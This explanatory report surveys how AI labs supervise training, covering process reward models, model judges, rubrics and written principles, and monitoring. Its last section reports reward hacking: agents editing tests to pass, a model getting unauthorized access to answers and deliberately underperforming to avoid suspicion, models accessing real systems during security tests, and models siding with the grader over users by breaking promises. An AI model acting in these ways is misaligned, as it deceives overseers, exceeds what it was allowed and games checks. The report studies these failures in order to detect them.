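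### Why Monte Carlo labels still depend on an answer key

A Monte Carlo label measures how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a given step. It depends on the model as well as the step, so the same step can get a different label if a stronger model writes the continuations. The method also requires an answer key to check the final answers.

Monte Carlo labels score each step, but only by how it affects the chance of a correct final answer. They show where in a solution that chance fell, which a plain answer check doesn't, and this helps a lab that wants more correct answers. However, they miss mistakes that don't change the answer, which are the mistakes that trace error counts.

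Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, measured the consequences in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained similar reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first mistake in a solution or indicate that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't do well by approving everything. They also had each reward model choose the best of eight solutions, and checked only the chosen solution's final answer.

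| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Choosing one of eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding mistakes, even though there were far fewer of them. But they covered different solutions from the other labels, so the cleanest comparison is between the two middle rows, where a Monte Carlo procedure and a model judge labeled the same data. The judge's labels were better for finding mistakes and slightly worse for choosing answers. None of the four reward models chose answers as well as a majority vote among the eight solutions, which got 66.2%.

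The order changes in the last column because a solution with bad reasoning but the right answer counts as a success there. On ProcessBench solutions of that kind, the reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Several publicly released process reward models had also become outcome reward models in practice, giving their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

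### Correcting the labels

The Qwen team responded by keeping only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a model judge agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. Training on this filtered data worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels, and a 7-billion-parameter model the team trained on filtered data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. So machine labels can work better than PRM800K's human labels if a lab makes enough of them and discards the doubtful ones.

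*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the repaired mistakes directly. A judge model checks each continuation that reached the right answer for text that revises or contradicts the step in question. If it finds any, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. On the mask problem, the three continuations that corrected five masks to six would count as failures, and the hard label would change to "wrong". This method raised the score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3.

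Xie and colleagues then trained a reward model on the corrected labels. Where its prediction differed from a label by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the prediction, and then they trained again. After three rounds the score reached 57.4, about the same as with human labels. In one of their examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on uncorrected labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8.

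The labels remained poor even after the judge corrected them. Before the retraining, about three in ten still differed from human labels on the same steps. The retraining also assumes that a confident reward model is more likely to be right than the label it contradicts. This assumption may be false if most labels for some type of mistake are wrong in the same direction.

Another approach keeps some human labels and uses them more efficiently. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a reward model to predict two probabilities for every step: that it breaks reasoning that was sound until then, and that it repairs reasoning that was not. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, then afterward it is

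p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair.

Suppose a solution starts out sound and its first step has an 80% chance of introducing an error, so the probability p that the solution is sound falls to 0.2. If the next step has a 70% chance of fixing an existing error and a 5% chance of introducing a new one, p rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.75. The model can therefore learn from a correct final answer without treating every earlier step as correct. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and a larger number of outcome labels, and they report outperforming Qwen's process reward model by 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

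### Asking a model to find the mistake

A model judge can replace an annotator by reading a solution and identifying the first wrong step. It doesn't need an answer key, and it writes one analysis per solution instead of dozens of continuations. Its labels are only as good as its judgment, which has improved quickly. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the Qwen team's comparison, scores 61.2 on ProcessBench. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model released a few months later, scores 81.6.

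Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, used QwQ-32B as the judge but sent it only the solutions that their reward model, ActPRM, was unsure about. ActPRM has several prediction layers on top of one shared model. A solution goes to the judge if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the layers' average prediction is less than 95% confident or the layers disagree noticeably. In a trial with 100,000 solutions, this method matched the result of labeling everything and halved the labeling cost. They then ran ActPRM on about 1.06 million new solutions and had the judge label the 563,030 uncertain ones. The resulting model scored 75.0 on ProcessBench.

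They estimate that their labeling required models to generate 6% as much text as Qwen's. Skipping the confident cases saved less than half of the judging, so most of the difference probably comes from not using Monte Carlo continuations. They estimate that Qwen's labels took more than 17 billion tokens, so theirs took roughly a billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $1,000. At the $7 per usable solution that Sun and colleagues paid, human labels for the same solutions would have cost about $4 million.

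ActPRM still makes more mistakes than its judge, and selecting uncertain cases does not correct mistakes that the judge makes confidently. People are also still needed to measure how good a judge is. The ProcessBench scores are meaningful only because experts marked the mistakes by hand.

### Training without labels or answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, look for the first mistake in a solution without using step labels, answer keys or a judge's written verdicts. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability that an ordinary language model gives to that sign. If the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after three steps, the hypothesis that the first mistake is in step 2 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The hypothesis of no mistake scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16.

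The model's judgments are better when it is given several marked solutions together, because the earlier ones serve as examples. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore score whole batches, and use reinforcement learning to train a process reward model to pick the marks with the highest joint score. They had to correct for the fact that a batch could score very well simply because every solution had its first mistake marked at the same position.

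The resulting model averages about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time, but well below the best models trained on labels. But when it chose among eight solutions, it was right 60.1% of the time, about the same as an otherwise identical model trained on PRM800K's human labels (60.0%).

The unsupervised model was even more robust than the one trained on human labels when used as a reward for reinforcement learning. When a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained against the human-labelled reward, it collapsed into reward hacking within 50 updates, while training against the unsupervised reward finished with no sign of hacking. With a general-purpose model of the same size, however, both rewards eventually led to hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference, so it is too early to conclude that labs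 can do without human labels in long training runs.

### Results outside mathematics

Most of this work uses mathematics problems, and the reward models transfer badly to other subjects. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) tested several on MR-Ben, a benchmark where the task is to find the first mistake in solutions from six fields. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 in mathematics but averaged 28.2 in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's data fell from 25.8 to 4.6. A model trained on PRM800K's human labels also fell, from 47.7 to 21.4, so machine labeling is not the only cause.

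Pisano and Navigli generated exact step labels from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, delivering cargo and the Tower of Hanoi. A program called a planner can compute the shortest solution from any position, so it can grade any move. An impossible move gets 0, a move into a dead end 0.25, one that requires backtracking 0.5, a legal but inefficient one 0.75 and an optimal one 1. The planner graded about 985,000 moves from 14,714 puzzles on ordinary processors. Adding these graded moves to the training data raised the Math-Shepherd model's average score outside mathematics from 4.6 to 18.4, and Qwen's from 28.2 to 31.8.

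These scores are still low, and planners work only where the rules are completely known. For a contract or a diagnosis, a lab would probably have to rely on a model judge and pay lawyers or doctors to find out how often it is wrong.

### When there is no final answer to check

Proofs are harder to label automatically because the reasoning is the whole result, so a program has no final answer to compare. DeepSeek left them out of R1's training data, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company later trained a model to write them.

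The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts then gave each proof in a random sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. They scored whole proofs, not individual steps. The team doesn't report how many proofs the experts scored. Scoring one proof per problem would have cost about $1.5 million, assuming half an hour per proof and the $170 an hour that recruiters advertise for physicists.

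The team next trained a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. A verifier that correctly scored a bad proof 0 therefore earned the full reward even if the errors it listed did not exist. To fix this, the experts also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used those scores to train a second model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the verifier's score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the second model's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs.

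The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model, which also had to assess its own work. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the model scored it 0, but it earned nothing if the model claimed it was correct.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and human scoring took longer. The team replaced the experts in stages. At first the verifier produced several analyses of each proof to show the experts where to look. Confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, so the team soon handed that job to models as well:

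- The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and other model runs voted on whether each reported error was real.
- If enough analyses with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof got that score.
- If no analysis found a genuine error, the proof got a 1.
- The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment but give no figures. The finished model's competition proofs are better evidence, because experts graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

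Human labels had become an upfront cost that did not grow with the amount of training. But agreement among many runs of the same model can't reveal an error that they all miss, so a lab using this method still needs experts to check a sample occasionally.

### Programs that check every step

A formal proof checker removes that uncertainty. Mathematicians or models write the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle. A program tests whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and results it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A proof that passes has no wrong steps, so its trace error is zero, and nobody has to label the steps. In reinforcement learning, the check gives a verifiable reward that covers the whole process.

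The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is an extreme example of this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours, or some 24 years of full-time work, to read its 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

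People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, since a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This takes one careful judgment per statement, like writing an answer key, and doesn't get harder as the proof gets longer.

Few fields have a comparable checker, because it needs a language in which every claim has an exact meaning and rules for deciding whether each step is allowed. Mathematics has both, along with large libraries of formal definitions. Law and medicine have no set of axioms that determines whether a contract clause is reasonable or a symptom is worth investigating. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by agents can have several good outcomes, depending on context, preferences and long-term consequences.

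Software can be checked partly without people. A lab could have a model prove that a patched program never crashes when it opens an empty file. But a program that deletes the file would also satisfy that theorem, so someone first has to specify what the program should do with an empty file.

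## How do rubrics and written principles stretch a small number of expert hours?

Once a person has decided what a program should do with an empty file, software can check any number of patches against that decision. Rubrics and written principles let experts' decisions be reused in the same way on work that ordinary software can't grade. A model grades the work using what the expert wrote, so the lab pays for the expert's time once and after that only for computing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts write grading guidance for long scientific tasks, and an automatic grader uses it to score models' answers at minimal cost.

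The savings depend on how often the lab reuses the standard. Suppose a physicist earns $170 an hour and takes ten minutes to grade a response, as in the earlier price comparison. Suppose a rubric takes four hours of expert time, including a second expert's review. The model's verdicts cost almost nothing by comparison. The grader that Plesner and colleagues described would need about 14 GPU-hours to grade 96,000 rollouts, or roughly $28 at $2 per GPU-hour.

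| Rollouts on one task | Expert grades every rollout | Expert writes one rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 hours, $450 | 4 hours, $680 |
| 128 | 21 hours, $3,600 | 4 hours, $680 |
| 5,000 | 833 hours, $142,000 | 4 hours, $680 |

Having the expert grade the rollouts is cheaper for a single group of 16, but the rubric is cheaper for 25 or more. Eight passes through the task give 128 rollouts, and a lab would probably reach 5,000 only by using the task in several training runs.

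For 1,000 tasks with 128 rollouts each, writing rubrics takes 4,000 expert hours, while grading every rollout by hand takes about 21,000. Experts can also write rubrics before training starts, so they don't have to keep pace with the training run.

Rubrics still require more expert hours as a lab adds tasks, while a general set of principles doesn't because the same text applies to every prompt. However, the grader then has to infer from the principles what an expert would have spelled out in a rubric for each case.

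### From human labels to written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used written principles to replace the human comparisons that labs had relied on to make models harmless. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticized its answers according to a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses using one of 16 principles, and its choices became labels for a reward model. The researchers still used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, alongside about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness.

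A year later, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google estimated that a person would charge $0.67 to compare two summaries and that GPT-4 would cost $0.06, even though it judged each pair twice, in both orders, to reduce bias. At those prices, 183,000 comparisons would cost about $123,000 with people and $11,000 with the model.

The cheaper AI labels worked about as well as human labels. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. When they compared the two trained models directly, they chose each about half the time. But summarizing online posts requires no special expertise, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model can replace a lawyer or a doctor.

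OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) replaced human labels on how a model should refuse or answer unsafe requests. Those labels became outdated when the safety policy changed, and annotators filled gaps in the instructions with their own preferences. For example, some favored responses to self-harm requests that gave a US hotline number, which is little use to someone in another country.

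"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" describes a method that breaks a safety policy into short statements a grader can judge true or false, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response is judgmental". The researchers used about 500 responses labeled by people to tune the grader's instructions, then combined its verdicts with a reward model for helpfulness. On a measure that balances avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. If the policy changes, a lab can edit the statements without collecting a new set of comparisons.

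*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, removed the need for people to write example answers. A model read the relevant part of the safety policy and wrote reasoning that applied it to a request. A judge model with access to the policy selected the best examples. The researchers trained the main model on these examples without showing it the policy, so it had to learn the policy's content. In later reinforcement learning, the judge scored the answers without seeing the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might have encouraged deception.

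More recent documents describe written standards as a regular part of training. According to the report on Kimi K2 (2025), a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, the model compares its own responses using several rubrics, some written by people. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that grades general tasks with a separate rubric for each prompt, while reasoning and agent tasks still use rule-based outcome rewards. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. None of these documents states how many human hours went into the standards.

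### A rubric can grade the result or the work

A rubric can provide outcome supervision, process supervision or both, depending on its criteria. For the bug report, "the program handles an empty file" applies to the result. "The agent reproduced the crash before editing any code" applies to an action, and "the explanation identifies why the program crashed" applies to the reasoning. The grader needs to see the agent's commands for the second criterion and its written reasoning for the third.

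Process criteria take less expert time than step labels because the expert doesn't have to read each rollout. But the expert has to predict which steps will matter. If no one thought to include a criterion about deleting backups, grading with the rubric will miss a deletion that an annotator reading the session could notice.

The training tasks that labs buy usually check results. Barber and Denain give four examples of purchased environments:

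- In a code repository, a program runs tests on the repair.
- In a copy of Airbnb, the grader checks which listing the agent chose.
- In a copy of a Bloomberg financial terminal, it compares the agent's figures with the correct ones.
- In a copy of Excel, it compares the finished spreadsheet with a reference.

All four can be graded without looking at the steps the agent took. Vendors also sell tasks that a model grades with a rubric, and a rubric could cover more. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many repairs pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. Another mentioned models that passed by finding a solution online or opening a later version of the code that already contained the repair. A rubric criterion about the agent's actions could catch this, although removing the later versions from the environment is simpler and more reliable.

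### Training on expert rubrics

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), Surge AI tested what a modest number of expert rubrics can achieve. Experts wrote 1,000 training prompts, mostly about business writing, scheduling and other office work, with 10 to 40 criteria each. A second expert reviewed every prompt, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. At $30 to $170 an hour and four hours per rubric, a set this size would cost $120,000 to $680,000.

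The experts tested their criteria on the model that would do the grading. An expert graded a sample response by hand and checked that the model gave the same verdict, then changed the response so that the correct verdict flipped and checked that the model's verdict flipped too. This exposed wording that people would interpret correctly but a model might not. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader marked "his heart" as a violation. The expert rewrote the criterion to refer to the repetition of stressed opening consonants.

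Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of the prompts, rewarding it for the share of criteria it met. On held-out prompts, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost matching a model about 60 times larger that hadn't had this training. The trained model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, two instruction-following tests written by other teams. These gains make it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one grader.

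Partial credit was probably essential. A model that meets each of 19 criteria 57.9% of the time, independently, would meet all 19 about once in 32,000 attempts. Real criteria are not independent, so full success would be more common, but a pass-or-fail reward would still have given every rollout in most groups a score of zero.

In a second experiment, the reward came from rubrics for customer-support tasks in a simulated company. GLM 4.6, a much larger model, made 16 attempts at each task. After one pass through the training tasks, it solved 36.8% of new tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use.

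Surge sells expert-written data, so it benefits from these conclusions. There is good evidence that rubrics can train a model, but weaker evidence that experts need to write them. Mehta and colleagues did not train a model on model-written rubrics for the same prompts, and the 4-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. They do cite separate research in which the same grader was about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

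### Can a model write the rubric?

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) at Handshake AI, another vendor of expert data, had GPT-5.1 write five draft rubrics for each task. They kept the draft whose criteria best separated a strong model's responses from a weak one's. GPT-5.1 then added missing criteria, removed misleading ones, and repeated both steps.

To test the machine's rubric, the researchers used it and an expert's rubric to score responses from eight other models. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across four sets of professional, consumer and medical tasks, the correlation averaged 0.359 for a first draft of the rubric and 0.428 for the finished version. The best competing method reached 0.393.

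A correlation of 0.428 is still quite low. Under standard statistical assumptions, the two rubrics would put a random pair of responses in the same order only about 65% of the time. The method also used experts' reasoning for the finance and law tasks and physicians' sample responses for the medical ones.

The machine's rubrics were still useful for training. Tkachenko and colleagues used them to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 medical prompts, then graded its answers to 500 others with physicians' rubrics. The model's score rose by 20.5% and was 4.5% higher than that of the same model trained with the best competing method's rubrics. The researchers did not train a model with the physicians' rubrics, so the experiment can't show how much performance a lab would lose by leaving experts out.

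Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics. A company that sells expert time benefits from that advice, but the low correlation also supports it. If an expert took one hour to review a draft instead of four hours to write a rubric, the $680 rubric in the table would cost $170 and pay for itself after about six rollouts.

### Adding criteria for the reasoning

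Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei tested whether grading a model's reasoning as well as its answer improves the model (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, 2026). They trained a model to answer questions about images, charts and documents. Several leading models wrote short rubrics, with about three criteria per question, that covered image details and reasoning steps as well as the final answer.

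The Huawei team used programs for as much of the grading as possible. For a criterion with a definite value, such as a time shown on a clock, a model copied the value from the response and a program compared it with the correct one. The copying model never saw the correct value, so it could not report that value by mistake. A judge model graded criteria that depended on meaning. A response that failed any essential criterion got no reward.

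The team trained on three different datasets and measured average accuracy across 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Before training | Answer checks only | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 73.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 73.5 | 77.4 | 78.2 |

Answer checks produced most of the improvement. The rubrics added 0.8 to 1.7 points, about a sixth to just over a third of the total gain. No one had to pay experts to write them, so even a small gain may be worth the computation. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team reported the training checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, though it did this for both methods.

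### Teaching the grader to give good reasons

A lab can also spend its expert hours on the grader. A grader that compares two responses usually writes a critique and then picks the better one. If training rewards only the choice, a grader that guesses at random will earn the full reward half the time, and training will then reinforce whatever critique it wrote. Checking only the final answer to a math problem has the same weakness, but a lucky guess is much less likely there.

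Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to supervise the reasons. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and Tencent, had 60,000 comparisons, of which only 12,000 came with a person's explanation. They trained a second model to predict the points that a good critique should cover, and to mark each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If a critique covers m points, misses u and misstates e, its score is

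2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The grader received this score as a bonus only if it also picked the right response, so a persuasive critique that led to the wrong choice earned no credit.

A 4-billion-parameter grader trained this way averaged 69.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9 for one rewarded only for its choices. For 12-billion-parameter graders, the scores were 70.3 and 67.4. Li and colleagues also used the two larger graders to train another model. Its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with the grader trained this way, but fell to 83.7 with the one rewarded only for its choices.

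For a lab with few experts, the most useful result is that the critique bonus didn't help when applied only to the 12,000 comparisons with human explanations. The 12-billion-parameter grader averaged 67.4, the same as with no bonus. It improved only when the second model extended the human standards to the other 48,000 comparisons. The human critiques were therefore valuable mainly as examples that a model could use to learn what to look for.

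### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader that is right about 95% of ordinary responses can still be a poor reward, because training pushes the model toward responses that the grader wrongly rewards. Yu and colleagues at Huawei tested their grader on 1,000 responses designed to fool it. It wrongly gave credit to 1.5% of irrelevant responses, 5.6% of plausible wrong ones, 11.5% of responses with no final answer, and 18% of deliberate attacks.

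If a model makes 16 attempts at a task, each using a different trick with an 18% chance of working, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. Training then makes the model more likely to use whichever trick worked. The success rate of attacks rose to 22.4% when the grader could see the correct values, and to 21.2% when programs didn't do the final comparison. In both cases, accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, so a lab that tested its grader only on ordinary responses would have missed the problem.

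Missing criteria can do similar damage even if the grader makes no mistakes. In the work by Tkachenko and colleagues, the step that improved the rubrics most was a search for such gaps. A model wrote bad responses that the current rubric might overlook, a reviewer model listed their faults, and those faults became new criteria. This raised the correlation with expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. The method can find only faults that the reviewer model recognizes, which is a problem if the task needs expertise that the model lacks.

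Criteria can also be too literal. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who wants to improve their Spanish and already summarizes economics articles in it. A rubric based only on the wording of the request might reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. To avoid this, the experts read several responses and restated what the user wanted before writing any criteria.

### When models can't apply the standard

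Some judgments are hard even with a written standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. This matters for labs that want to automate such research, because no program can check whether a proposal is worth pursuing.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal separately, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was 68% for judgments they still felt strongly about after the discussion.

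The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. To estimate how well people do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues compared that researcher's choices with scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher. Those scores matched the researcher's choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance.

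The models had the same rubric as the researchers but did not always follow it. They were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that this consideration drove their choice 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although only 18 pairs shared a question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

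If a grader's mistakes were random, one that is right 60% of the time could match one that is right 77% of the time by supplying roughly ten times as many labels. Labs can easily afford that many labels at model prices. But extra labels from a model, like those from hurried annotators, don't correct a consistent bias, such as the preference for proposals that answer the question directly.

The human labels in *TASTE* took 90 hours of researchers' time, or about one hour for each pair in the benchmark. For each of nine groups of 15 proposals, four researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing. A commenter on the forum post about the paper still argued that ten minutes per proposal was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models should have had web search and more time to think. The point about thinking time has some support, since Fable 5 scored 48% at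 its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

The benchmark is small, so a single model's score could be off by about ten points. It also contains only the pairs that people found easiest to judge. On more typical pairs the models might trail by less, because the researchers often disagreed with each other. Still, strong general ability doesn't seem to be enough to judge these pairs well, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of agents.

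Models do much better at research when they can measure the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and up to 40 hours on an H100 GPU. The model chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score, and cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt.

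In Sherburn's tasks, a bad idea produces a bad result within hours, and the model can drop it. A proposal for detecting deception in models that don't exist yet can't be checked this way, so a lab that wants to train a model to judge such proposals has to get its standard from experts. In TASTE, the experts' first judgments matched one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

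## Where do process checks matter for safety, and when can they do harm?

Judgments of how a model works can be useful even if they never become a reward. A lab can use them in three ways, which differ in cost and in their effect on the model:

- Step scoring gives each step or action a score during training and includes that score in the reward.
- Monitoring has a person or another model read the reasoning or actions and report anything suspicious, but keeps the verdict out of the reward.
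- Auditing has people examine a sample of the work afterward.

The table estimates the cost of human labor for a run with as many outputs as R1-Zero's, at ten minutes per output and $30 an hour. The estimates assume that a monitor flags one output in a thousand, and that 75,000 labeled solutions, the number in PRM800K, are enough to train a process reward model.

| Check | Outputs people read | Hours | Cost |
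|---|---|---|---|
| Step scoring by hand | 5,324,800 | 887,000 | $27 million |
| Step scoring with a process reward model | 75,000 | 12,500 | $375,000 |
| Monitoring by a model, with people reading what it flags | 5,325 | 890 | $27,000 |
| Auditing a random sample | 300 | 50 | $1,500 |

Auditing is cheap because its cost doesn't depend on the length of the run, but a small sample is likely to miss rare behavior. If a behavior occurs in a share p of outputs, a sample of n outputs has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing it at least once. For a sample of 300, that chance is 95% if the behavior occurs in 1% of outputs, but only 3% if it occurs in one of every 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behavior, people would have to read about 30,000 outputs, which would cost $150,000.

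OpenAI uses a monitor on its internal coding agents that reads the whole session, including the chain of thought and tool calls, and people see only the interactions it flags as potentially problematic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of the traffic. But it can miss problems it doesn't recognize, so people still have to audit some of the outputs it didn't flag.

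### How an outcome score can reward a harmful route

An outcome score is the same however the model reached the result. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In 95% of its rollouts it tries to repair the program honestly, and 40% of those repairs pass. In the other 5%, it edits the tests so that they always pass. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43. Editing the tests scores 0.57 above that average, while an honest attempt scores 0.03 below it on average, so training makes the agent edit the tests more often.

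The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict how fast such a behavior spreads. Let π be the share of rollouts that show the behavior, and g the number of standard deviations by which their rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The log-odds of the behavior, L, then grow at a rate of roughly

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. In the example, g is about 1.2. The behavior spreads about five times as fast when it appears in half of all rollouts as it does at 5%. If it appeared in only one rollout in 10,000, it would spread nearly 500 times more slowly than at 5%, and might stay rare for the whole run. A process check early in training can therefore do more good than the same check later, although the behavior is also harder to find then.

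A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended on the quality of an action. Traits that tended to appear with good actions became more common, those that tended to appear with poor ones became rarer, and a trait that never appeared could not spread.

Checking only results is riskier in other work than in mathematics, where a bad step usually spoils the answer. Elsewhere, a harmful step may have no effect on the result or may even improve it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that a company trains to earn money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can do so by emailing people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay, so measuring only profit would not reveal the harm.

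*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone checking only the final score would have seen a good but believable result.

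In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes such incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. We would expect this behavior if training rewarded only results, but the behavior doesn't prove that outcome rewards were the cause. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic also blames a failure of operational security.

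### Models that side with the grader

Reward hacking is a specific behavior, such as editing the tests, while reward-seeking is a broader tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models follow their graders' preferences or their users' by changing what the models believed about those preferences. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles and papers. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in Python and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They then measured how often each copy used the first style. The difference between the copies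 shows whose preference the model follows.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the model's preference changed comparatively little during training.

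The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete the task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
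|---|---|---|---|
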